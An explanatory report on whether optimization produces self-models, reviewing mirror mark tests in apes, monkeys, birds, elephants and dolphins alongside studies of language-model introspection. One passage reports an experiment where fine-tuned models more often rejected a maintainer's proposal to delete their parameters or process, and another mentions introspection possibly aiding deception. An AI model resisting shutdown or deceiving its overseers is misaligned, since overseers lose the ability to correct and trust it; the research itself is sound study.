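# Is self-modeling a convergent outcome of optimization in animals and trained networks?

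## What a self-model is and what convergence would mean

A self-model is an internal representation of a system's own body, abilities, states or behavior that the system uses to predict or control something. People have several, such as a sense of where their limbs are, an estimate of what they can remember, expectations about how they will act, and an idea of who they are from one year to the next. Other animals and some machines show parts of this. Chimpanzees use a mirror to find a mark on their own faces, and monkeys skip hard trials in perception tests. Some robots work out the shape of their own bodies, and language models (networks trained to predict and produce text) can sometimes report on their internal states.

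Evolution produced animals and machine training produced networks, and both are forms of optimization, meaning any process that keeps changes which raise a score. Optimization may therefore tend to produce self-models repeatedly from unrelated starting points. Similar signs of self-modeling could also have more ordinary explanations. Related species may have inherited the trait from one ancestor. An animal or a network may have learned to pass the test without having a self-model. Engineers may have built the self-model in, and a language model may only be repeating the way people write about themselves.

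If optimization tends to produce self-models, developers should expect them even in AI systems that nobody designed to have them. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) writes that a model able to report accurately on its own reasoning would be easier for users to understand. Lindsey also suggests, more speculatively, that the same ability might help a model deceive them.

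It also matters for moral status, the question of whose interests count for their own sake. DeGrazia, in *Animal Self-Awareness*, links different kinds of self-awareness to different interests. An animal that acts on goals has an interest in being free to pursue them, while a being with a sense of its own life story typically loses much more by dying early than other animals do. For machines, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) warn in *From cacophony to hierarchy* that people who wrongly take an AI system to be conscious may divert resources to it and give up monitoring that safety requires. They also warn that mistaking a conscious system for a tool may lead people to cause suffering on an enormous scale.

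### Three conditions

A self-model has to represent the system itself, and changes in the system's states have to update it. The system also has to use it to predict what will happen or to choose what to do.

In *Empirical perspectives from the self-model theory of subjectivity*, the philosopher Metzinger (2008) similarly holds that a system's own properties determine the content of its self-model, and that the system activates the model when it needs to regulate its interactions with the environment. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) adds that a system's representation of itself should differ, in structure or function, from its representations of other things. A robot that uses one camera and one piece of code to track every object in a room, including its own chassis, would not meet this condition, because it represents itself in the same way as the other objects.

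Ye (2026), in *From Prediction to Self*, sets a stricter standard, requiring that a self-representation improve prediction of what the system itself causes, that the network's own dynamics maintain it without outside supervision, and that a simple linear decoder can read it from the network's state. Linear readability makes a self-model easier to find, but a network could hold a good self-model in a code that a linear decoder misses, so this report's three conditions don't include readability.

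### Four things a system can model about itself

The most familiar thing a self-model represents is the body. Metzinger illustrates this with a patient of the neuropsychologist Vilayanur Ramachandran whose phantom arm had felt frozen for years. The man put his healthy hand into a box with a mirror, so that its reflection appeared where the missing hand would be, and tried to move both hands. He felt the phantom move, but when he closed his eyes it froze again. His arm was missing throughout, so the change was in his brain's model of it.

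A self-model can also represent the system's competence and knowledge, meaning what it can do, perceive or remember. Tracking these and acting on them is called metacognitive monitoring.

A system can also model its own behavior, both what it is doing now and what it tends to do. The simplest version is corollary discharge, an internal signal that marks a sensation as self-produced. Crickets, for example, use it to suppress their response to their own chirps (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*). Nearly all animals have such a mechanism, but most species fail mirror tests, so marking a signal as one's own is not the same as recognizing oneself.

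Identity over time is the strangest of the four, at least for software. An animal's body mostly determines whether it is the same animal tomorrow. A language model could identify with its parameter file, the process now running, the series of models it belongs to, or its goals, and deleting the parameter file would mean something different in each case.

A system may model one of these and not the others, so a result about a robot's legs is little evidence of whether a chatbot models its own future. DeGrazia likewise complains that many authors in animal research treat self-awareness as a single thing. He distinguishes four kinds: awareness of one's body as one's own and under one's control, awareness of one's place in social relationships, awareness of one's mental states, and a sense of having a life story (narrative identity).

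Psychologists often use a different criterion. In *Self-Awareness Part 1*, Morin defines self-awareness as the capacity to become the object of one's own attention. This requires more than a self-model, since a system can use a representation of itself without attending to anything. Morin also distinguishes private aspects of the self, such as emotions and traits, from those visible to others, such as the body, appearance and behavior.

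Kohda, Sogawa and Bshary (2025), in *On the mirror test and the evolutionary origin of self-awareness in vertebrates*, apply this distinction to animals. They argue that any animal that moves has to link its movements to the sensations that follow, and that if this link counts as public self-awareness, then worms and insects have it. They hold that private self-awareness also requires a mental representation of oneself. Morin classifies self-awareness by what it is about, and a face is a public feature, but Kohda and colleagues count a stored mental image of one's own face as private. An animal that recognized its own photograph would therefore have private self-awareness by their definition, but arguably only public self-awareness by Morin's.

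### Hard cases

A thermostat senses the room's temperature, compares it with a target and switches the heating on or off. The state it uses for control represents the room rather than the thermostat itself. DeGrazia describes a similar animal that senses a need for food, smells food and moves toward it, all automatically, with no internal model of itself within a wider world. A thermostat that learned how many minutes its own furnace takes to warm the house would be closer to having a self-model, because it would represent its own effects, revise that representation from experience and use it to decide when to start heating.

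A robot arm with two joints can predict where its hand will go. If the upper arm and forearm have lengths l₁ and l₂ and the joints are at angles θ₁ and θ₂, the hand's horizontal position is l₁cos θ₁ + l₂cos(θ₁ + θ₂), and its height is the same expression with sines. The controller uses this to calculate where the planned angles would put the hand, and corrects the plan before moving. This is a narrow self-model. Sensors in the joints keep the angles current, but nothing updates the lengths, so if someone bends the forearm, l₂ will stay wrong. Metzinger discusses a four-legged "starfish" robot that goes further by comparing motor commands with sensor readings to infer its own structure. After losing part of a leg, it revises the model and learns to limp.

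A learned controller is harder to judge than one with a written formula. Ye trained a small network whose predictions compensated fully for its own actions. Yet when the network had recently stopped acting, a decoder reading its internal state detected this only 12.3 percent of the time. A system's good control of its own movements therefore doesn't show what kind of representation it uses.

People are most likely to disagree about the classifier. Suppose a network labels images and gives each label a well-calibrated probability, so that 80 percent of the labels given 0.8 are correct. The probability may be an estimate of the network's own reliability, or it may only reflect the image, since a blurred photograph is hard for anyone to label. Either way, the classifier has no self-model if no part of the system uses the probability. A rule that passes doubtful images to a human would use it,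 but would not settle whether it is about the network or the image. To test that, one could damage a layer of the network, leave the images unchanged and see whether the probabilities fall along with the accuracy.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and Hu, 2025) proposes a related standard for introspection. The process must yield information about internal states more reliably than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. In the paper's experiments, language models judged their own temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, no better than they judged that of other models. For the classifier, the comparison would be a second network that sees the same images and tries to predict the first one's mistakes. A self-model doesn't require this privileged access (people learn their height from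 a tape measure), but where a system has it, there is much stronger evidence that the system's own states update the model.

The last case is a chatbot that has memorized a description of itself. Lindsey sets four criteria for introspective awareness. The description must be accurate, it must depend causally on the state it describes, that influence must run inside the model rather than through its earlier outputs, and the model must represent the state as its own before putting it into words. A model that calls itself a transformer because its developers trained it to say so meets the first criterion but fails the second, because it would say the same thing if its architecture were different.

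Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, show that a memorized self-description can still change a model's behavior. They fine-tuned five language models on short dialogues stating what "I" refers to, with 1,200 dialogues for each of five answers: the parameters, the running process, the model family, the goal or the preferences. They filtered out anything that expressed a wish, an intention or a value. They then gave the models written scenarios in which a maintainer proposes to end one of the five things and leave the rest alone. Models trained to identify with their parameters rejected the deletion of those parameters 45 percentage points more often than the original models did. The corresponding increases were 52 points for the running process, 27 for the family, 24 for preferences and 8 for the goal. The training did not increase resistance in general, since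 rejection rates fell in 14 of the 20 comparisons where the proposal targeted something other than what the model was trained to identify with.

So the description is about the model, and the model uses it, at least in hypothetical choices between labeled options. But the experiment doesn't show that the model's own states update the description, so it falls short of a self-model under the three conditions. That difference may not reassure anyone trying to predict the system, because a fixed self-description that guides choices will keep guiding them when it is wrong.

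### Optimization and convergence

Natural selection needs inherited variation and differences in reproduction. In the simplest case, if a variant makes up a fraction p of a population and leaves w offspring on average, it will make up p·w/w̄ of the next generation, where w̄ is the average for the whole population. The variant therefore spreads if w is greater than w̄.

Gradient training adjusts a network's numbers, its parameters θ, to reduce a loss L(θ) that measures how badly the network does on its training examples. The training program calculates how the loss would change with each parameter, then changes them all slightly in the direction that reduces the loss: θ_new = θ_old − η∇L(θ_old), where η sets the size of the step. This is only loosely analogous to evolution, because selection acts on a population of variants and on genes that guide the growth of a brain, while gradient training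 adjusts one network's connections directly.

Neither process needs the system to represent what is happening to it. *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* (2026) calls this blind modification, and applies the term to the network and its optimizer together, because the network alone only undergoes the change. Optimization therefore doesn't automatically produce a self-model. One will appear if it raises the score enough to outweigh the resources it uses and no less demanding method does as well, or if it is a by-product of something else that raises the score.

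Convergence occurs when separate lineages, or separate training runs, independently arrive at the same kind of solution. Octopuses and vertebrates both have eyes in which a lens focuses an image onto a retina, but their last common ancestor, which lived more than 500 million years ago, had no such eye. The anatomy is consistent with separate origins. In vertebrates, the nerve fibers run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave a blind spot where they exit, while in octopuses they run behind. Yet both animals build their eyes with the help of the gene Pax6, which they inherited from that ancestor. Bird and bat wings also combine inherited and convergent features, since the arm bones come from a shared four-limbed ancestor but flight evolved separately in each lineage.

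Self-models could well be a mix of inherited and convergent traits too. All moving animals might have inherited the link between movement and sensation from a common ancestor, while mirror self-recognition might have evolved several times. Kohda and colleagues favor shared ancestry, with self-awareness already present in early vertebrates, over the hypothesis that it evolved separately in great apes, elephants, dolphins and the crow family.

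Shared training data raises the same problem for networks that shared ancestry raises for animals. If two language models trained on much the same text both have self-models, that is poor evidence that each developed one independently. All language models also learn from text written by people, who have self-models and often write about them. Chandaria and colleagues observe that nobody thinks an animal in pain learned its behavior by imitating other animals in pain, whereas a language model did learn its version by imitation. A self-model in a robot or small network trained without human text is better evidence of convergence, provided that engineers did not build it in.

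The strong form of the convergence claim is that capable optimized systems will have self-models, largely regardless of their task. Chandaria and colleagues come near this claim when they argue that the features that matter in theories of consciousness, including a self-model, overlap closely with the requirements of general intelligence. They call this the most speculative part of their work. Their assessment of current language models is less favorable to the claim, since they judge that these models have a partial self-model within a conversation and none that lasts from one conversation to the next.

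Measurements by Li and colleagues also count against a simple link between self-modeling and capability. They placed the same text in a conversation either as the model's own message or as someone else's. In 13 of 25 models, internal representations distinguished the model's own message, and seven of those models could also say which messages were theirs. How far a model got on these two measures had almost no correlation with its score on a benchmark of graduate-level science questions (0.07 across 16 models) and only a moderate one with its total size (0.42). A model that lacks this internal distinction might still represent itself in other ways, so the strong claim could still hold, but its proponents have to specify which kind of self-model capability is supposed to bring. The claim is close to obvious for a model of the body in anything that moves, but it is a bold prediction for a model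 of identity over time.

In its weak form, convergence means that certain conditions favor self-models. For example, Lei (2023), in *Sociality and self-awareness in animals*, reports that social species are more likely than solitary ones to recognize themselves. In a controlled experiment, Ye trained two versions of a network to encode whether they were currently acting. In one, the network's own state drove the action, which changed what the network sensed next; in the other, matched random noise replaced the action. After Ye removed the training signal, the encoding stayed 94.9 percent accurate in the first version and fell to 53.9 percent, near chance, in the second. The self-representation lasted where it helped prediction. But Ye had used a dedicated training signal to create it and then froze the parameters, so the experiment tests what maintains a self-representation, not whether ordinary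 training would produce one.

### Self-models and consciousness

The three conditions do not include phenomenal consciousness, which is subjective experience, or what it is like to be in a given state. Metzinger holds that a self-model can be entirely unconscious and that the system that has it need not be alive. He gives the starfish robot as an example of both.

Several theories nonetheless make self-models central to experience. Metzinger argues that selves don't exist. There is only the experience of being one, and that experience is the content of a self-model that the brain has built into its model of the world. *The attention schema theory* (Graziano and Webb, 2015) proposes that a brain directs its attention better if it has a simplified model of attention, much as it moves an arm better with a model of the arm. The content of that model leads the brain to conclude that it has subjective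 experience. Researchers have since given artificial networks attention schemas. According to higher-order theories, a mental state is conscious when the system represents itself as being in that state. *Illusionism Big and Small* counts the attention schema theory as a higher-order theory, because a model of attention is one cognitive process representing another.

Critics dispute the connection between self-modeling and consciousness. They object that under higher-order theories, a conscious higher-order thought would need another thought above it, and so on without end, while it is hard to see how an unconscious one could make anything else conscious. They also object that the attention schema theory explains why people believe and say they have experiences but not the experiences themselves. Its defenders reply that the apparent feel is the illusion the model creates. Under integrated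 information theory, self-modeling does not make a system conscious, because consciousness depends on the system's physical cause-and-effect structure. A program on an ordinary computer could model itself in any detail and still lack the right structure. When Chandaria and colleagues combined such theories in a probabilistic model, the probability of consciousness in current language models ranged from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on which theories they favored and how they read the evidence.

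## The mirror mark test and what passing it shows

The mark test, which uses a mirror and some dye, is the best-known test for a self-model in animals. The psychologist Gordon Gallup introduced it in *Chimpanzees* (1970), which reported that chimpanzees recognized their own reflections and that monkeys apparently could not. Researchers have since given the test to dozens of species. Much of the case for or against convergence in animals depends on which species pass and what passing shows.

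### Gallup's experiment

Gallup kept each of his wild-born, preadolescent chimpanzees in a small cage in an otherwise empty room. According to Nautilus' *What Do Animals See in a Mirror*, the animals had a mirror for eight hours a day over 10 days, and he watched them through a hole in the wall. At first they treated the reflection as another chimpanzee, bobbing, vocalizing and making threats. After two or three days they began to use the mirror to look at themselves. In *Self-Recognition in Primates*, Gallup describes them grooming parts of the body they could not see directly, picking food from between their teeth, blowing bubbles and making faces.

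Gallup took this as self-recognition but worried that other scientists would not trust his impression. He therefore anesthetized each chimpanzee, removed the mirror, and painted the top of one eyebrow ridge and the upper half of the opposite ear with red dye. He had tested the dye on his own skin to make sure he could not smell or feel it. After the animals woke, he counted how often they touched the marked spots without a mirror, then brought the mirror back and counted again. They touched the marks more than 25 times as often with the mirror as without it. Some also looked at and smelled the fingers they had used.

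Gallup then marked several chimpanzees that had never seen a mirror. They ignored the dye and reacted to the reflection as if it were another chimpanzee, so the first group must have learned to recognize themselves during the 10 days. Rhesus, stumptail and crab-eating macaques failed even after up to 21 days with a mirror. Gallup later gave another crab-eating macaque over 2,400 hours of mirror exposure across five months, and it failed too.

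Animals that pass the mark test usually go through four stages. They first respond to the reflection socially, as if it were another animal. Then they inspect the mirror, for example by looking behind it. Next they repeat unusual movements while watching the reflection, which would let them check whether it moves when they do. Finally, they use the mirror to examine their own bodies.

Later experimenters added controls to Gallup's original ones, each aimed at a different ordinary explanation:

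| Control | Explanation it addresses |
|---|---|
| A period with no mirror | The animal touches that spot anyway |
| Marked animals that have never seen a mirror | Any marked animal would touch its face on seeing a reflection |
| A sham mark, applied the same way but invisible | The animal feels the mark or remembers the handling |
| A mark on the wrist or belly, which the animal can see directly | The animal has no interest in marks |
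| Counts for the unmarked ear and eyebrow | The animal is touching its whole face more |

### Whether the mirror causes the touching

The last control came out of a dispute with the psychologist Cecilia Heyes. In *Self-recognition in primates*, Heyes (1995) points out that in every successful test the period without the mirror came first, a few hours after the anesthetic. Chimpanzees touch their faces a lot, so if they were still groggy in that period and livelier once the mirror was present, they would touch the marks more often in the second period by accident.

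Heyes also objects that Gallup reported totals for whole groups, which conceal how individual animals did, and that other laboratories found much smaller effects. Swartz and Evans tested 11 chimpanzees, which averaged 3.3 touches in half an hour without the mirror and 2.9 with it. Only one touched its marks more with the mirror. The psychologist Daniel Povinelli led a study of 30 chimpanzees, which averaged 2.5 touches without the mirror and 3.9 with it. The standard deviation with the mirror was 8.0, so a few animals must have done much of the touching.

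Heyes asked for an experiment that counted touches to marked and unmarked areas, both with and without the mirror. If M and U are the touches to marked and unmarked areas, the measure is (M − U) with the mirror minus (M − U) without it. Recovery from an anesthetic should raise M and U by about the same amount and leave this measure near zero, but it should be positive if the animal sees the mark in the mirror.

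Povinelli, Gallup and colleagues (1997) tested Heyes's objection in *Chimpanzees recognize themselves in mirrors*. Gallup, Anderson and Shillito report in *The Mirror Test* that the chimpanzees concentrated almost entirely on the marked brow and ear, and only when they could see themselves. Their interest was strongest just after the mirror appeared and soon faded, whereas it would have risen gradually if the anesthetic wearing off had caused it. These results answer Heyes well. Gallup and colleagues also claim that chimpanzees have passed without anesthesia, but this is a weaker answer because, as Heyes had already noted, the study they cite gave no counts. Heyes was right, however, that the effect varies between animals. Even among young adult chimpanzees, only about three-quarters show clear self-recognition.

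### From a touched mark to a self-concept

Gallup concluded in 1970 that the chimpanzees had a concept of self. His reasoning has four steps:

1. The animal touches the mark because it sees the mark in the mirror.
2. It does this because it takes the reflection to be an image of itself.
3. It could not do so without already having a representation of itself.
4. That representation is a self-concept, which includes a sense of being the same individual over time.

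The 1997 experiment supports the first step, but an animal could see the mark in the mirror and touch its own face without taking the reflection to be itself. Boyle's *Mirror Self Recognition and Self-Identification* gives the example of an animal that sees a marked stranger and wonders whether it is marked too. Even Povinelli, who led the experiment, has suggested that the animal may see the reflection as an odd object it can control by moving. It would then touch its own brow to affect the object.

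Neither reading easily explains the rest of the chimpanzees' behavior. Seeing a stranger with food in its teeth would give a chimpanzee little reason to pick its own, yet the chimpanzees were picking their teeth before anyone had marked them. In Discover's *The Tarzan Syndrome*, Gallup calls the inspection of the fingers the clincher, because it shows that the animal expects to find the red substance on its own skin. Povinelli's reading can explain this if the chimpanzee assumes that whatever is true of the odd object in the mirror is also true of its own body. But an animal that assumes this is already using the reflection as information about itself.

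The psychologist Robert Mitchell accepts the third step but not the fourth, because he thinks an animal can recognize itself using a representation of its body, without thinking about its mind. He explains self-recognition by kinesthetic-visual matching. An animal uses feedback from its muscles and joints to form a rough visual image of its own outline, which changes as it moves. It compares this image with the reflection and finds that the two have the same shape and move together. If the animal also knows that a mirror image shows the thing it looks like and moves with, it can infer that the reflection shows its own body.

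Boyle agrees that an animal can pass the mark test without knowing anything about its own mind, but doubts that Mitchell can explain why monkeys fail. Monkeys see much of their own bodies directly and can use mirrors to find hidden food. Shoji Itakura taught Japanese macaques to reach for a box while seeing their own arm only in a mirror, but they still failed to recognize themselves. Boyle argues that they cannot form the thought "that's me." An animal that feels hungry never has to work out who is hungry, but an animal that sees a reflection has to work out whose it is. Boyle compares the missing step to Winnie-the-Pooh's discovery that he made the tracks he has been following around a thicket. Mitchell could reply that the monkeys lack something more specific, namely kinesthetic-visual matching. No animal sees its own face directly, so without this matching a monkey has nothing to compare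 the reflected face with.

The philosopher John Schwenkler, in *Mental vs. Embodied Models of Mirrored Self-Recognition*, doubts that the animal makes an inference at all. He proposes that one's own reflection changes with one's movements in a distinctive way, and that an animal can learn to respond to this pattern directly, much as people learn to hit a ball. Part of the evidence is that some children pass the mark test one week and then fail it for several. This evidence is weak, because a toddler may lose interest. The case of a brain-damaged man known as FE is more striking. He correctly identified an examiner's reflection beside his own but took his own for a stranger who "moves about freely with us." He understood mirrors and could speak of himself, so those two abilities together are not enough for self-recognition. His case does not show whether an animal could recognize itself without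 them.

The fourth step has the least support. Gallup holds that a sense of identity develops through social life, and tested this on chimpanzees reared in isolation. Wild-born chimpanzees touched their marks about 13.5 times as often as the isolates did. His team then took three other isolates and housed two of them together for three months. Those two showed the first signs of self-recognition, and the one left alone did not. With three animals this is only suggestive, and Gallup concedes that isolation may have damaged the isolates' ability to learn. Heyes also points out that chimpanzees' self-directed behavior at mirrors increases up to about age 15 and then drops sharply, and it is hard to believe that they acquire a self-concept while growing up and lose it as adults.

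Gallup also argues that an animal aware of its own mind can use that awareness to infer what others think, so animals that pass the mark test should be better at this. The human evidence for such a link is mixed. Gallup and colleagues report that autistic children have difficulty inferring what others are thinking, and that as many as 30 percent of them never recognize themselves in a mirror. But at least 70 percent do recognize themselves, despite this difficulty. Gallup and colleagues also cite a finding that pairs of infants who recognize themselves imitate each other for long periods, which they connect with taking another's perspective. This finding fits Mitchell's view equally well, since copying a movement requires matching what one sees to what one feels.

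Experiments could separate these accounts by removing one source of information at a time. A live video shows the animal's appearance and matches its movements, while a delayed video or a photograph shows only its appearance. An animal that relies on matching, or that merely controls an odd object, should fail with the delayed video, while one that has stored a picture of itself could pass. This is why researchers later showed photographs to cleaner wrasse. Testing Gallup's fourth step requires comparing how animals that pass the mark test and animals that fail it perform on tasks about what others know, after checking that both groups learn equally well.

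A self-model requires much less than Gallup's self-concept. If Mitchell is right, a chimpanzee that passes the mark test has a representation of its own body, updates it as it moves, and uses it to guide its hand to a spot it cannot see. That meets all three conditions for a self-model of the body, but it doesn't show whether the animal has a model of its mind or its past.

### Trained pigeons and macaques

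The behaviorist B. F. Skinner considered it bad science to speculate about animal minds from mirror tests, according to Nautilus' *When Does a Consciousness Test Not Test for Consciousness*. With Robert Epstein and Robert Lanza, he set out to get pigeons to pass. *On Pigeons and People* (Epstein, 1981) describes how they trained two separate skills in 10 to 15 hours over 10 days. With no mirror present, the birds learned to find blue stickers on their own bodies and peck them for food. They also learned, while wearing no stickers, to face a mirror, watch for a blue dot that flashed on the chamber wall, and turn to peck where it had been.

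For the test, the experimenters stuck a dot on each bird's breast and put a white bib around its neck. The dot showed below the bib while the bird stood upright, but the bib covered it when the bird bent to look. While the mirror was covered, none of the three birds pecked at the dot. When the experimenters uncovered the mirror, the birds began pecking within seconds at the part of the bib that hid the dot. One continued for more than six minutes without receiving any food.

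Epstein argues that Gallup's chimpanzees must already have had both skills, and that the idea of a self-concept only distracts from the search for the behavior's causes. Gallup and colleagues reply that the training was like giving people the answers to an IQ test. This is a little unfair, because no one had taught the pigeons to look in a mirror for dots on their bodies, and they combined the two skills themselves. The stronger reply is that the pigeons did nothing else with the mirror, such as preening in front of it, as one would expect if they had recognized themselves. The result has also been hard to reproduce. One later team failed, while another succeeded with two trained birds.

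A trained pigeon could have passed the mark test without representing its body as its own. It had learned that a dot in the mirror corresponds to a real dot nearby, and it may have treated its breast as another surface where dots appear. Touching the mark is therefore weak evidence of self-representation in an animal with this kind of training, and how the animal uses a mirror without rewards is more informative.

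On that measure, rhesus macaques did better. Chang and colleagues reported in 2015 that macaques passed the mark test after extensive training, and published a second study in 2017. Popular Science's *The test used to see if animals are self-aware might not actually work* describes the second study. The monkeys learned over several weeks to touch a point of light that the experimenters projected onto their faces, and training continued for about two weeks after they reached perfect scores. Back in their home cages, the monkeys then used mirrors to inspect their faces, although nobody had trained or rewarded them for it.

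Boyle notes that Anderson and Gallup dismissed the 2015 result as a simulation of self-recognition. Their review, *Mirror self-recognition* (2015), emphasizes spontaneous self-exploration in great apes, and the 2017 macaques showed something close to that. Two primate researchers interviewed by Popular Science agreed that the monkeys had gone beyond their training. Annika Paukner thought the monkeys had come to understand mirrors better and was not sure their sense of themselves had changed, but Abigail Rajala, whose laboratory gives monkeys mirrors from infancy, thought they showed self-awareness.

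Paukner's interpretation is simpler. A monkey can scratch an itch on its forehead without looking, so before any training it has a model of where its face is. It lacked a connection between that model and the image in the mirror. On this view, the training supplied the connection and so produced mirror self-recognition, but it did not create the monkey's self-model of its body. Chimpanzees also have to learn the connection, though they need only a few days and no rewards. The gap between apes and monkeys on the mark test may therefore depend more on how easily they learn to use a mirror on themselves than on whether they have a self-model.

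### Why failing the test is weak evidence

Suppose, for illustration, that animals able to recognize themselves pass the test half the time, because some are uninterested or distracted, and that animals without the ability pass by accident 5 percent of the time. If an animal was equally likely to have or lack the ability before the test, a pass would raise the probability of self-recognition from 50 to 91 percent, while a failure would lower it only to 34 percent. Testing more animals of the same species helps less than one might expect, because the same obstacle may stop all of them.

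Eye contact is one such obstacle. In many species a long stare is a threat, and gorillas tend to hide from mirrors, perhaps to avoid the gaze of what looks like another gorilla. Experimenters have tried to prevent this by setting two mirrors at an angle so that the animal can't meet its own gaze. Gallup and colleagues report that primates that don't recognize themselves then make fewer social responses but still don't examine themselves, so fear of eye contact doesn't fully explain their failure.

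Other animals may fail the test because they see the mark but do not care about it. In one experiment, more children passed after helping to clean a spot off a doll's face, presumably because they had learned that such spots should come off. Researchers can check an animal's interest in marks by putting one on its wrist or belly, where it can see the mark without a mirror. *Self-recognition in chimpanzees and orangutans, but not gorillas* reports that gorillas failed even with a control for interest in marks, so indifference does not easily explain their failure. Many tests on other species have had no such control.

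Human children provide the clearest false negatives. Scientific American's *Kids (and Animals) Who Fail Classic Mirror Tests May Still Have Sense of Self* describes the unexpected results Tanya Broesch got when she took the test outside the United States and Canada, including to Kenya. In some non-Western countries, children as old as six have trouble passing. Nobody concludes that they lack a sense of self. They may have little experience with mirrors, or different ideas about what to do with a strange mark.

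The mirror test is also poorly suited to species that rely mainly on smell. The biologist Marc Bekoff moved patches of his dog's urine and found that the dog seemed to recognize its own scent in the new places. Alexandra Horowitz developed this into a controlled experiment, using an added smell as the mark. Dogs distinguished their own odor from other dogs' and sniffed it longer when Horowitz had altered it. Garter snakes have passed a similar test with olive oil as the mark, investigating their own odor more closely when it contained the oil.

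Dogs may linger over any familiar smell that has changed, which could explain the dog experiment without self-recognition. A foreign odor on a dog's own urine might also mean that another dog has marked the same spot, which is worth investigating whether or not the first dog has a concept of itself. In the snake experiment, the researchers also added the oil to other snakes' odor, and this did not attract the same interest, so the oil alone cannot explain the result. But a snake probably knows its own odor best, and a change in a very familiar smell may be easier to notice. A better comparison would be the odor of a long-term cage mate with the same oil added. In addition, neither the dogs nor the snakes went on to search their own bodies for the source of the strange smell, which is the step that made Gallup's result persuasive.

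## Which mammals and birds recognize themselves in mirrors

Chimpanzees pass the mark test, but researchers disagree about almost every other species. In *Self-recognition in animals* (2020), Gallup and Anderson accept only chimpanzees and, to some degree, orangutans. Other researchers add bonobos, gorillas, dolphins, elephants, magpies and house crows. In many of the disputed cases, only one or two animals passed, so the conclusion depends heavily on how the experiment was done.

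| Species | Animals tested | Result | Repeat tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 92 in one large study | 21 clearly explored themselves at the mirror; about half of those passed | Passes in several studies |
| Orangutan | Small samples | Some passed | Passes in more than one study |
| Gorilla | 1 to 6 per study | Touched the mark in 8 of 15 studies | Mixed |
| Asian elephant | 3 | 1 passed, once | All 3 failed two months later |
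| Bottlenose dolphin | 2 | Both reported to pass | Positive results with 2 and then 4 more |
| Beluga whale | 4, of which 2 marked | 1 passed one of its 13 analyzed tests | None |
| Eurasian magpie | 5 | 2 passed | 0 of 8 |
| House crow | 6 | 4 passed | 0 of 5 |
| Carrion crow | 12 | None passed | 0 of 7 |
| Azure-winged magpie | 7 | None passed | 0 of 6 |
| Common raven | 10 | None passed | None |

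### Apes and monkeys

Even among chimpanzees, many fail tests of mirror self-recognition. *Mirror-Induced Behavior in the Magpie (Pica pica)* (Prior, Schwarz and Güntürkün, 2008) reports that when Povinelli's team gave mirrors to 92 chimpanzees, 21 clearly used them to explore their own bodies and nine more gave weak signs of doing so. The share was highest, at about 75 percent, among those aged 8 to 15. Only about half of the 21 passed the mark test. Estimates of the youngest age at which chimpanzees pass range from two years and four months to three years and nine months.

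On average, only a quarter to a third of nonhuman animals tested pass the mirror test, according to *Comparing the Performances of Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and Gorillas (Gorilla gorilla gorilla)*. If a quarter of a species could pass, none would pass in a sample of three animals 42 percent of the time.

Orangutans have the next best record. Brecht, Müller and Nieder (2020) judge that they pass reliably, as chimpanzees do. Bonobos use mirrors to explore parts of their bodies they can't otherwise see, and some reviewers say they also try to remove marks. Gallup and Anderson leave bonobos out, although they are the chimpanzee's closest relatives, so it would be odd if they lacked the ability.

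Gorillas are the most confusing case. In *Mirror self-recognition in gorillas (Gorilla gorilla gorilla)*, Murray, Anderson and Gallup (2022) reviewed the published studies and scored the methods of each on up to 15 criteria, such as whether the experimenters controlled for the smell and feel of the mark. Methods improved over the years, but the results did not become more positive, and studies with better methods did not find stronger evidence of self-recognition. Murray and colleagues suggest that gorillas in general may not show compelling evidence of it.

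Their count of eight positive mark-test studies and seven negative ones needs some care, however. Four of the seven counted as negative are experiments by one team on the same two gorillas, and one of those experiments had no mirror. One of the gorillas, a male called Mopie, later used a mirror to remove a sticker from himself, though only after training.

The positive studies also have problems. Five of the eight tested only one gorilla each. One of these animals, Xebo, touched the mark and smelled his fingers before he reached the mirror, so he may have felt the paint. Another, Otto, discovered his mark by accident when he pressed a water bottle to his face and paint came off on it. Researchers reported that Koko, a signing gorilla, passed, but they refused to let Gallup examine their videotapes. Some gorillas may well recognize themselves, but these studies give no good estimate of how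 many.

Untrained monkeys almost always fail the mark test. *Rhesus Monkeys (Macaca mulatta) Do Recognize Themselves in the Mirror* (2010) nonetheless argues that the test misses an ability macaques have. The macaques in the study ignored ordinary marks but used mirrors to examine their head implants, which surgeons had attached for brain recordings. A monkey can presumably feel an implant, so touching it proves little, but looking at it in a mirror is harder to explain without self-recognition.

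### Elephants, dolphins and belugas

An elephant can reach most of its body with its trunk, so it can take the mark test in the usual form. An early attempt with two Asian elephants failed, but the mirror was small and out of reach. Plotnik, de Waal and Reiss (2006) therefore gave three females at the Bronx Zoo a mirror almost 2.5 meters tall that they could touch (*Self-recognition in an Asian elephant*). The elephants tried to look over and behind it, and later brought food to eat in front of it. One pulled her ear slowly toward the glass with her trunk.

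Keepers then painted a white cross on one side of each elephant's head and an invisible cross on the other. An elephant called Happy touched her head 12 times while at the mirror or within 90 seconds of leaving it, each time on or near the visible cross. The other two elephants touched neither cross. Happy ignored her marks when the keepers painted her again, and none of the three responded two months later.

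Plotnik and colleagues take the later failures as a sign that the elephants could not feel or smell the paint. The failures are limited evidence of this, because Happy could have grown used to the feel of the paint just as she could have lost interest in the sight of it. A visible mark with the mirror covered would have been a better control, but they left it out because the elephants stayed in pairs and a companion might have reacted to the mark first. Still, the comparison between the two sides of Happy's head makes this a better result than most single passes. Its main weakness is that it comes from one elephant in one session.

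Dolphins cannot touch a mark on their heads, so researchers count a dolphin as passing if it turns the marked part of its body toward the mirror more than it did before marking. Two adult males reportedly passed in 2001, but critics, including Gallup and Anderson, objected that the controls were poor and that it was hard to tell when a twisting dolphin was inspecting a mark.

Morrison and Reiss (2018), in *Precocious development of self-awareness in dolphins*, followed two young dolphins for three years. Bayley, a female, passed one of three mark tests, and Foster, a male, passed five of nine. To minimize handling, Morrison and Reiss did not first touch the dolphins with a marker that leaves no visible trace. In three of Foster's tests, the pen malfunctioned and left a partial mark or no visible mark. In two of those tests he still turned the area toward the mirror more than before, and they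 counted both as passes. Foster may have learned to expect a mark from the pen and gone to the mirror to check, but he may also have been responding to the pen's touch.

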